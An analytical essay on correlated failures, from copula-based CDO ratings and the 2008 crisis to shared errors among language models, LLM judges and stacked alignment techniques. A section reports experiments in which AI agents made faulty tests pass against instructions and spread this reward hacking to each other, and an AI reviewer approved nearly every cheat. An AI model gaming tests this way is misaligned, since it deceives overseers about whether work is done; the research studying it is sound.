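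The table shows how the tranches' ratings changed when only the correlation within pools changed. Ratings are letter grades without plus or minus signs, and "none" means that a tranche was too risky for the scale.

| Tranche | Correlation 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, junior | none | D | C | CC |
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | BB |
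| CDO-squared, junior | C | D | none | none |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | B | C | CC |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AA |

The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared falls from AAA to B in a single step because more of its underlying tranches lose money. It starts to take losses when the 40 underlying tranches have together lost 6% of their value, equivalent to 2.4 of them being wiped out. At the baseline, each underlying tranche has a 2% chance of any loss, so on average fewer than one loses money. At a correlation of 0.60, that chance is about 12%, and on average almost five lose money.

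The senior tranche of the CDO-squared looks robust because its rating is based on the assumption that the pools are independent of each other. This is the most favourable assumption available, and it does not hold for mortgage pools exposed to the same national housing market.

### Three meanings of a correlation of 0.20

The published baseline does not fit a default correlation of 0.20. The paper's default probabilities are 97.52% for the junior tranche, 2.07% for the mezzanine tranche and 0.00% for the senior tranche. Our own recalculation, which follows, uses the one-factor Gaussian model described earlier, in which a bond's unseen score is the shared variable V multiplied by a factor loading, plus private noise. The square of the factor loading is the latent correlation.

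The junior tranche loses money if any of the 100 bonds defaults. Each default loses half of the bond's value, so the mezzanine tranche loses money at 13 or more defaults and the senior tranche at 25 or more. Defaults are independent given V, so the number of defaults given V has a binomial distribution. The table compares a loading of 0.20 with a latent correlation of 0.20.

| Shared variable V | Loading 0.20: one bond defaults | Loading 0.20: mezzanine loses | Latent correlation 0.20: one bond defaults | Latent correlation 0.20: mezzanine loses |
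|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3.0% | below 0.01% | 1.0% | below 0.01% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.08% | 3.3% | below 0.01% |
| −1 | 7.0% | 2.3% | 9.0% | 12% |
| −2 | 10.2% | 22% | 20% | 98% |
| −3 | 14.3% | 69% | 37% | 100% |
| Average over all V | 5% | 2.07% | 5% | 9.4% |

A loading of 0.20 reproduces the published 2.07%, and it also gives 97.5% for the junior tranche. The latent correlation is then only 0.04. The paper defines default correlation as the indicator correlation, which would require a latent correlation of 0.50. So "0.20" could mean three different things, with very different results:

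| Meaning of 0.20 | Latent correlation | Indicator correlation | Junior defaults | Mezzanine defaults | Senior defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor loading | 0.04 | 0.01 | 97.5% | 2.07% | 0.003% |
| Latent correlation | 0.20 | 0.06 | 85% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Indicator correlation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 56% | 12% | 5.2% |

The other columns of the ratings table also suggest that the labels are loadings rather than latent correlations. With loadings of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the senior tranche defaults with probability 0.8%, 3.6% and 6.3%. On the paper's scale, these correspond to A, BBB and BB, which are the published ratings. The mezzanine ratings also match. If the labels were latent correlations, the senior tranche would be rated BBB instead of A at 0.40.

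The paper's main conclusion still holds, because the ratings respond strongly to correlation. But the bonds in its baseline are nearly independent, which is the only reason a senior tranche with just 12% of the pool beneath it gets an AAA rating. Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistake if they report a correlation between failures without saying which kind of correlation it is.

Raising the correlation tests only the strength of dependence, since the copula stays Gaussian. Donnelly and Embrechts argue that the shape of the dependence mattered too, and that many companies would have avoided AAA senior tranches if they had tested them with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula. The t copula test would indeed have been alarming. Keeping the loading at 0.20 and switching to a t copula with four degrees of freedom raises the senior tranche's default probability from 0.003% to about 2.8%.

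However, switching to the t copula also makes ordinary joint defaults more common, raising the probability that two given bonds both default from 0.29% to 0.70%. A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.29 produces the same 0.70%, and the senior tranche then defaults with probability 2.7%, almost the same as under the t copula. Nearly all of the danger to this tranche therefore comes from the rate at which pairs of bonds default, and an analyst using a Gaussian copula with the right correlation would have found it. The copula's shape could matter more for safer bonds, where the analyst has to extrapolate further.

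### Implied correlation and the losses of May 2005

In 2003 and 2004, investment banks created standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, and these tranches soon had public market prices. Traders used these prices to calculate the implied correlations described in the previous section, which should have been the same for every tranche of a pool but differed.

In a companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that the most senior tranche always required a higher correlation than the mezzanine tranches. A copula of the wrong shape could cause this, as noted earlier, but one of their interviewees pointed to transaction costs. He said the model might give a yearly premium of 0.03% for insuring the safest tranche, but nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.10%. If he is right, those costs explain part of the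 discrepancy.

Mezzanine tranches caused a different problem, because one price could imply two correlations. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, the value of the mezzanine tranche falls as the correlation rises to 0.80 and then recovers, so most values in that range occur at two correlations. J.P. Morgan's modellers avoided this with a method called base correlation. They modelled a tranche covering losses from 3% to 6% using two others, one covering 0% to 3% and one covering 0% to 6%. The value of a tranche that starts at zero always rises with correlation, so each price implies only one correlation. The method became standard, but it still assigned several correlations to one pool.

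In May 2005, some investors lost money because these correlations changed. Hedge funds had been insuring the lowest tranches against default for a high fee, and had offset the risk by buying insurance on mezzanine tranches. They sized the two positions to cancel out if the credit of every company in the pool worsened equally. On 5 May, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. Donnelly and Embrechts note that the news surprised the market because an investor had put $870 million into General Motors the day before.

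Trouble at two companies threatens the lowest tranche, which takes the first losses, but barely affects the next one, the mezzanine. The cost of insuring the lowest tranche rose, so the funds lost money on the insurance they had sold. According to the interviews by MacKenzie and Spears, one large fund then began to close its position, which raised that cost further and lowered the price of mezzanine insurance. Others with the same trade lost on both the insurance they had sold and the insurance they had bought. On some days, no correlation made the standard model match the market prices.

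This episode was nearly the opposite of the later crisis, although writers often treat it as an early warning about the copula. The two companies had not defaulted, and the funds lost money because implied correlation fell. The trade was exposed to changes in that correlation, which the model holds constant. One interviewee told MacKenzie in January 2007 that nobody was naive enough to think such a hedge worked if anything else changed.

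### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Losses in the main crisis were much larger. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64% of the downgrades. Financial institutions wrote down $520 billion, including $218 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, which were made largely from mortgage tranches. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs alone, the insurer AIG $33 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion.

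These CDOs were far less diversified than you would expect from the number of loans behind them. On average, 70% of their collateral was securities backed by home mortgages, and another 19% was tranches of other housing CDOs. About three quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. An index of BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities from early 2007, which had traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar, stood at about 5 cents in August 2008.

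CDOs of corporate debt did better. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one rating agency's records to follow 916 CDOs until July 2009. By then, agencies had downgraded 79% of the AAA tranches backed by asset-backed securities, compared with 30% of those backed by corporate loans. The agencies used Gaussian models for both groups, so the choice of copula cannot explain the difference. The gap may be somewhat misleading, because large-scale downgrades of the loan-backed tranches had only begun that April.

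Downgrades and falling market values could also do serious damage without a default, as they did at AIG. The company had insured $78 billion of CDO tranches with mixed collateral, and its contracts required it to deposit cash with its customers as the tranches lost market value or as its own credit rating fell. Donnelly and Embrechts report that these deposits rose from $2.7 billion at the end of 2007 to $31.5 billion in September 2008, when the US government rescued the company. In March 2009, its main regulator said that the insured tranches had still not caused any credit losses. Even a perfect version of Li's model would not have predicted these cash demands, because it describes only default times.

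### Salmon's charge and the replies

Salmon's magazine article *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) made the case against the copula famous. Salmon wrote that Li's formula would be remembered as "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis. He argued that it reduced an intractable problem to one constant, which let banks turn almost anything into AAA securities, and that managers trusted the number because they did not understand the mathematics. He also identified a flaw in the data. The model's correlations came from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against default and had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared.

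MacKenzie and Spears found that the agencies had little data on how mortgage securities defaulted together and set the correlations mainly by judgement, so the part about the data does not match how they rated mortgage CDOs. Standard & Poor's used 0.3 for two securities from the same sector, the same value as for two companies in the same industry. These ratings would have changed very little without Li's paper, because the agencies were slow to adopt his contribution. Standard & Poor's rating software did not model default times until December 2005, and Fitch continued to run a one-period model year by year.

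Donnelly and Embrechts call the blame placed on mathematics "entirely unjustified", although they also say that the model is too simple and that misused mathematics partly contributed to the crisis. They mainly argue that the flaws were already known. In March 1999, at a conference at Columbia University, Embrechts spoke about the pitfalls of correlation, including the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence. During the coffee break, Li told him that he wanted to apply copulas to the new credit derivatives. After the losses of May 2005, the *Wall Street Journal* described the model's limits on its front page. Embrechts is defending his own field, but these events are public and their dates are known.

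The interviews are better evidence because some took place before modellers had a crisis to explain away. MacKenzie and Spears spoke to eight modellers before the summer of 2007, and five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, a young modeller at a hedge fund, defended its speed and flexibility but conceded that it underestimates extreme events. Five people are a small sample, and the 2005 losses may have influenced them. Still, their opinions contradict the picture of specialists who believed whatever the formula produced.

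Modellers kept using the Gaussian copula because their banks depended on it. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the bank to record the expected profit immediately, since that determined the year's bonus. Accountants allowed this only if the valuation used the copula, the market's standard model. Risk managers judged hedges by the same model, and a monthly service compared each bank's valuations with those of its competitors. A better model would have produced prices and hedges that looked wrong under all these checks. One modeller said the main purpose of a model in his bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

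The trading desks that used the model in this way did not sink their banks. Interviewees spoke of losses of around a billion dollars, while it took roughly $20 billion to $50 billion to threaten a global bank. Losses of that size came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments usually handled, often relying on the agencies' ratings. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, and the firm had no model of its own.

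### Errors in the marginals

Coval and colleagues say that default correlations, default probabilities and recoveries all turned out worse for investors than the ratings had assumed, whereas the popular account assumes that the default probabilities were right. Lending standards had fallen, with more loans lacking full documentation, and forced sales reduced what lenders recovered from defaults.

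Their simulation shows how much this matters. Here they kept the correlation at the baseline and changed only the probability that a bond defaults.

| Tranche | Default probability 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | none | none |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

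Doubling the default probability lowers the senior CDO tranche to A, as doubling the correlation label did. The change in the marginals lowers the CDO-squared ratings further. The mezzanine CDO-squared tranche falls off the rating scale at a default probability of 10%, and the senior tranche drops to B at 12.5%, though no correlation in the earlier table took that senior tranche below AA.

The agencies' assumptions about mortgages could easily have been wrong by this much. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its subprime ratings if house prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. The firm's chief executive, quoted by Coval and colleagues, said Fitch answered that its models would break down completely and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch had assumed that prices would keep rising, as they had for 50 years.

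Traders also made a separate error about recoveries. Before the crisis, they usually assumed that creditors would recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed, which meant a pool could not lose more than 60% of its value even if every company defaulted. During the crisis, the market price of insurance on the safest tranches rose so high that no correlation could reproduce it. MacKenzie and Spears report that modellers solved most of the problem by letting recoveries fall when the economy is bad, while keeping the Gaussian copula. This changed the size of losses and made it depend on the shared variable.

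A single missing downturn causes errors in both the default probabilities and the correlation. In the one-factor model, suppose each loan has a true default probability of 5% and a latent correlation of 0.20, but an analyst has data only from periods when the shared variable V was above its median. She will observe a default rate of 1.6%. She will also estimate a latent correlation of about 0.05, because her data lack the bad periods in which defaults cluster. Large-scale subprime lending was so recent that its records came almost entirely from good periods.

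The crisis doesn't separate the two errors either, because it was a single nationwide fall in house prices, or roughly one draw of V. A wave of defaults in one period could mean that the agencies underestimated the average default probability, or that they got the average right but underestimated the correlation. Distinguishing these explanations requires data from many periods, or from many regions whose housing markets move separately. The downgrade counts therefore show that the joint forecast was badly wrong, but not that the marginals were correct.

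### Ratings above the model's output

Blaming the model also assumes that the ratings followed it. Griffin and Tang checked this by comparing the share of each CDO that the agency's model would allow to be AAA with the share actually rated AAA. They first built a simple Gaussian copula simulation from each pool's average inputs. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, so the agency's method was fairly standard.

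The actual ratings correlated only 0.49 with the model. On average, AAA tranches exceeded the size the model allowed by about 12% of the CDO, and 84% of the adjustments favoured the issuer. The weakest deals gained the most. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA share of 43%, but the agency granted 69%. In the top fifth, where the model supported 85%, the adjustment was essentially zero.

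Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as outside insurance or an experienced manager, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which is evidence against the agency having known something reassuring that the model left out.

The agency also relaxed its marginal standard, the limit on each tranche's own default probability. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed between January 1997 and March 2007 met the published AAA limit, and most met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own limits, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB. Their data come from a single agency. The BBB average also depends on that agency's inputs, so it is not an estimate of the tranches' true risk.

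Issuers could download the rating software before choosing the collateral. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still get a large AAA tranche. A high yield usually means that the market considers a security risky, so these programs tended to select assets whose risk the model underestimated. Demand from CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of risky mortgage securities, who had examined the underlying loans carefully. Using a model with low default probabilities and modest correlations therefore helped to produce loans that defaulted often and together.

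## Common causes that pairwise correlations miss

The fall in US house prices weakened every mortgage pool at the same time. It was a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes many components fail at once. A modeller who knows the correlation between every pair of components can still be badly wrong about how often all of them fail together. Some of the best recent data on this come from language models, because researchers can give dozens of models the same questions and count those that every model gets wrong.

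### Three components with identical pairs

Suppose three components each fail 10% of the time, and any two of them fail together 2% of the time. The probability that all three fail is at most 2%, because each pair's 2% includes the cases where all three fail. It can be as low as zero.

| Outcome | If t = 0 | If t = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No component fails | 76% | 74% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 24% |
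| Exactly two fail | 6% | 0% |
| All three fail | 0% | 2% |

Both columns have the same failure rates, pairwise joint failure rates and pairwise correlations. If a system fails only when all its components fail, it never fails in the left column but fails in one run out of 50 in the right column.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Three components each fail in 50% of runs, and each pair fails together in 25%, as if the components were independent. Yet all three can fail together in as many as 25% of runs or in none, compared with 12.5% under independence.

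The problem grows with the number of components. For ten components, the failure rates and pairwise rates are only 55 of the 1,023 numbers needed to determine the joint distribution. Calculating the co-failure rate from pairs therefore means relying on a model for the rest.

### The common-shock model

The simplest model with a common cause assumes that a shock occurs with probability π and makes every component fail. When there is no shock, each component fails independently with probability a. This gives

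P(one given component fails) = π + (1 − π)a,

P(two given components fail) = π + (1 − π)a²,

P(all n components fail) = π + (1 − π)aⁿ.

As n grows, aⁿ shrinks toward zero but π stays constant, so the co-failure rate never drops below π, however many components an engineer adds. In the example above, the first two equations give π = 1.22% and a = 8.9%.

In the one-factor Gaussian model, by contrast, the probability that all n components fail shrinks to zero as n grows. Given the shared variable V, each component fails independently with probability p(V), so all n fail with probability p(V)ⁿ. Since p(V) is below 1 for every value of V, p(V)ⁿ shrinks to zero, and so does its average over V.

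The table compares the two models when both have a failure rate of 10% and a pairwise failure rate of 2%. Matching these rates in the Gaussian model requires a latent correlation of 0.265. The table also includes a Clayton copula that has the same two rates and tail dependence among failures.

| Components | Independent | Gaussian | Clayton | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
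| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 0.58% | 1.29% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.096% | 0.091% | 1.22% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.005% | 1.22% |
| 20 | below 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0002% | 1.22% |

With ten components, the probability that all of them fail together is about 200 times as high under the common-shock model as under the Gaussian model, although no data on pairs could distinguish the two models.

The co-failure rate in the Clayton column also falls to zero, which may be surprising because the Gaussian copula is usually criticised for lacking the tail dependence that the Clayton copula has. Tail dependence describes how two components fail together as the definition of failure gets stricter, whereas here the definition stays fixed and the number of components grows. The Clayton copula also has a hidden shared variable, and whatever its value, each component still has some chance of working, so the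 chance that they all fail falls towards zero as more are added. The rate levels off above zero only if there is some condition under which every component is certain to fail.

A real shock may make each component almost certain, rather than certain, to fail. If each of 67 components fails with 99% probability during a shock, independently of the others, all 67 fail in about half of the shocks. With 1,000 components, they would almost never all fail. So in a pool of moderate size, near-certain failure has much the same effect as a true floor.

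### Sixty-seven models on 330 mathematics problems

Chen measured co-failure among 67 language models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition problems whose final answers a program can check. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong out of the 330 that every model had answered, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

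This rate limits the gain from combining the models. A router sends each question to one model and a vote picks the most common answer, but neither can return a correct answer that no model gave, so neither can exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router would add 11 points. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tested four routers, and none captured more than about a tenth of the possible gain.

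Chen then asked whether the pairwise data would have predicted the 17 problems. The first prediction uses a one-factor Gaussian copula with the average tetrachoric correlation, 0.78. The second gives each of the 2,211 pairs of models its own latent correlation. The third uses a Clayton copula fitted to the average rate at which pairs fail together.

| | Co-failure rate | Problems out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
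| Observed | 5.2% | 17 |
| Gaussian, one latent correlation | 2.1% | 7 |
| Gaussian, separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% | 8 |
| Clayton | 2.6% | 9 |
| Gaussian, indicator correlation used by mistake | 0.16% | 0.5 |

The last row shows the result of using the indicator correlation, 0.53, in place of the latent correlation the model needs. The observed rate is then 32 times the predicted rate, but nearly all of that gap comes from using the wrong correlation. Chen says an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake. With the right correlation, the ratio is about 2.5, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

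Letting every pair have its own correlation hardly helps, so the assumption of equal correlations isn't the main problem. However, no multivariate normal distribution has exactly the 2,211 correlations that Chen estimated, so Chen replaced them with the nearest valid set. This lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74 and probably made the prediction somewhat too low.

The Clayton copula has a tail dependence coefficient of 0.69 here but predicts only half of the observed failures, so tail dependence alone does not explain them all, at least in this family of copulas. Chen concludes that there is a common cause that no pairwise statistic can represent. The ratio also grows with the size of the pool, from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for all 67, as it would if there were a common cause. However, other patterns would also produce this growth, such as a group of problems that each model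 gets wrong 99% of the time. These data are not enough to distinguish such problems from impossible ones.

Two further tests gave similar results. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 13 of 298. That count is 8.3 times the one-factor prediction. Most of the increase from 2.5 to 8.3 comes from a lower latent correlation, which makes the prediction smaller. With the correlation from MATH-500, the ratio would be 3.3. On competitive programming, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems, which is 3.1 times the one-factor prediction and 1.7 times the prediction with separate correlations.

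### Wrong keys and faulty graders

All 67 models would also "fail" if the answer key were wrong or the grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00", and lists ambiguous wording as another common fault. These faults are common causes too, but they are in the test, so the failures they produce are not evidence about what the models share.

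On MATH-500, the excess over the Gaussian and Clayton predictions is eight to ten problems, so a few faulty problems would account for much of it. Chen doesn't report checking the 17 problems for faults. The confidence interval doesn't account for this risk, because Chen computed it by resampling the same problems, including any faulty ones.

Results from outside the study make a fault more likely. *MATH-500 Benchmark*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 (High). The model therefore missed about 3 of the 500 problems, so it must have got at least 14 of Chen's 17 right. GPT-5 (High) was not in Chen's pool, but the newer GPT-5.5 was, and no model in the pool scored above 83.6%.

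Wrong answer keys probably don't explain those 14 problems, since GPT-5 (High) would have missed them too, unless it had memorised the wrong answers. The way Chen ran or graded the models is a more likely cause. Chen reran answers that had been cut off for length, and left out models sold only as reasoning variants. The grader compares final answers automatically, and Chen acknowledges that it can penalise wordy models. An earlier grader's estimate of one model's accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

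Grading faults of this kind can be very common among the questions that strong models always miss. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one of the other cases, the grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same value as √6P/18.

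Audits of other tests found fewer faults:

| Audit | Questions examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* | 7 on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong option | 6 had a wrong key or several correct options |
| *Physics* (2025) | 157 answers on which two related models agreed but were marked wrong | 6 wrong reference answers |
| *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) | Statistics questions that at most one model got right | 2 wrong keys |

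The results differ mainly because they come from different models. The two models in the *Physics* audit were fairly small and came from one family, so they had many real errors to share. A strong model makes few real errors, so faulty questions account for a larger share of its apparent ones. Agreement among the models also matters. Bradley found 160 questions that all 37 models missed, but on most of them the models chose several different wrong options, and he considers faulty keys the exception. *FormInv* (2026) planted eight wrong labels in a mathematics test and caught them all by flagging any item on which at least six of eight models disagreed with the label.

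Somebody should therefore read the models' answers to Chen's 17 problems. If most models give the same answer to a problem, the answer key or the grader may be wrong. The shared answer would still need checking, because models also make real mistakes in common.

The programming result is more trustworthy because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, which reduced 140 problems to 63. But among these there were only five that no model solved, and the Gaussian model with separate correlations predicts about three. If that prediction were right, five or more would occur about one time in six. So the audited result is too small to establish an excess over the prediction, and the larger MATH-500 result has not been audited.

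### Multiple choice and free response

Chen compared question formats using GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the multiple-choice version, at least one of the 52 models with complete results answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, a co-failure rate of 12.7%.

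The subject matter was the same in both versions, so mathematics and programming are not special in producing joint failures. The number of questions that every model fails depends on the grading. It is 3 if one judge's approval is enough and 19 if all five judges must approve. The judges all used the same reference answers, so an error in one of those answers would mislead all five.

The contrast with multiple choice is weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 18 models knows the answer to a question and each picks one of the four options at random, at least one will be right 99.4% of the time. Multiple choice can therefore hide nearly every case of shared ignorance, and a co-failure rate of zero doesn't show that some model knew each answer. Real models don't guess independently, so joint failure is more likely than this calculation suggests, but one lucky guess still removes a question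 from the count.

The free-response figure is usually the relevant one for a practical system, because users rarely provide a list of options that includes the right answer.

### Shared wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests show which wrong option each model picks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared these choices across 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

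Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size. Better models may therefore not check each other more reliably.

But errors in the answer key could produce some of that pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of a test's questions and good models answer those questions correctly. These questions make up a tenth of the recorded errors for a model that scores 70%, and almost a third for one that scores 90%. Any other good model will have the same errors recorded. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 models' ratings of job applicants, using human ratings as the standard. An error in a human rating has the same effect, because every model that disagrees with it counts as wrong.

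The hiring data also show a joint outcome for more than two models. In a simulation, up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at any of the 20 firms. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so this is not an error rate, but it does show that having many firms to apply to gives an applicant little protection.

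Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models are by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two models write in similar ways if a compression program can shorten their texts much more together than separately. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the correlation averaged only −0.22. The comparison accounted for how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer, which should remove much of the effect of errors in the answer keys. Majority votes by groups of five models picked using this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other, equally capable groups.

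A more direct method is to count joint failures. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) builds a list of models by repeatedly adding the one that correctly answers the most questions missed by every model already on the list. This uses joint failures among any number of models, whereas a similarity score would use only pairs. Across ten datasets, the system needed a median of 24% fewer model calls than an earlier method with the same guarantee on total failures.

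They also tried correcting each query's estimated failure probability for dependence, but that worked less well. All the models in a group failed on so few of the same questions that the correction was noisy, and the validation step usually turned it off.

### Judges that share errors with the models they grade

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model under test will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues used language models as judges on questions with known answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, most of all those from its own company. It underestimated better models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

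Adding judges does not help much if they all miss the same mistakes. To measure this, one first has to deal with an ordinary common cause, the difficulty of the questions. Two models with nothing else in common will still fail together on hard questions. In April 2026, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, proposed a test that allows for this, and applied it to 18 models from six families. For each pair of models it works as follows:

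1. Measure a question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that fail it.
2. Estimate how likely each of the two models is to fail at that level of difficulty.
3. Multiply the two probabilities to get the joint failure rate expected if difficulty were the only link.
4. Subtract this from the actual joint failures, and average the differences over all questions with more weight on easy ones.

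Kuai and colleagues found significant excess dependence. The higher a pair scored on the index, the more biased the judge tended to be towards approving the other model's wrong answers. The correlation was 0.51 on multiple-choice questions not used to build the index, and 0.44 on MATH-500. A second index, based on choosing the same wrong option, gave 0.52 and 0.46. Giving less weight to judges that depended strongly on each other or on the model under test raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote.

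The evidence that some pairs of models are more dependent than others is stronger than the evidence that there is any excess dependence at all. The measure of difficulty is imprecise because it is based on only 16 other models. Two questions with the same measured difficulty can therefore differ in true difficulty, and that difference alone will raise the rate of joint failures above the rate expected under the test.

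The weighting also hides any cause that affects the whole pool. A question that every model fails has the highest possible difficulty and gets a weight of zero. This usefully keeps questions with wrong answer keys out of the index, but it would also exclude a blind spot shared by all 18 models, which is the most damaging kind of failure for a panel of judges.

### Contagion among agents

Components can also fail together through contagion, where one failure leads to another. Contagion requires the components to interact, whereas a common cause can act on components that never do. A table of final outcomes may look the same in both cases, so telling the two apart usually takes an experiment.

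In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

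One of the experiments isolated a common cause. Some agents read an extra sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. None of them saw another agent's work. Of the 68 agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that didn't read it. Putting that sentence in the instructions of a thousand separate agents would raise the cheating rate of all of them.

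Other experiments isolated contagion by changing what agents saw of their teammates' work. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in the model that Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap overstates contagion to some degree because exposure to cheating neighbours was not randomly assigned. In some networks, for example, honest agents posted warnings that made both an agent and its neighbours less likely to cheat. Cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the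 second.

Contagion changes the marginals as well as the dependence, so by the definition used so far it is more than a dependence failure. Suppose one agent cheats 4% of the time, and a second agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% of the time otherwise. Vaid reports these overall rates for agents with and without an accepted cheat in view. Both agents then cheat in 3.8% of runs, compared with 0.16% if they were independent, and the second agent's cheating rate almost doubles, to 7.6%. An evaluator who tested the agents separately would get both the joint rate and the second agent's rate wrong.

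The remedies also differ, since keeping agents apart stops contagion but would not have helped against the misleading sentence. Catching each cheat is not enough either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. Most of these experiments used a single model and a planted cheat, so the rates may not carry over to other systems.

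### Shared failure modes of alignment techniques

Developers of AI systems also combine safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails, a strategy called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 10%. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

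Even weak pairwise dependence can remove most of the benefit. In the common-shock table above, each component also fails 10% of the time and each pair fails together only 2% of the time, but all ten fail together in 1.2% of runs, more than 100 million times the rate under independence.

Nobody can count joint failures of alignment techniques in future systems, so Dung and Mai looked for conditions that could defeat several at once. They considered seven techniques:

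- training on human feedback
- training on feedback from another AI
- debates between AI systems in front of a human judge
- using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model
- breaking hard tasks into parts that humans can supervise
- changing a model's internal representations
- "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals

They compared the techniques against seven general failure modes, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers being unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes but differ in notable ways.

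Dung and Mai's analysis rests on judgement, much as the rating agencies' correlations for mortgage securities did, and it gives no probabilities. They count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a non-negligible chance that a technique fails. If ten techniques shared such a condition and each failed half the time, independently, all ten would fail in only about 0.1% of the cases where the condition arose. A list of shared failure modes identifies possible common causes, but the co-failure rate depends on how likely each technique is to fail once the condition holds.

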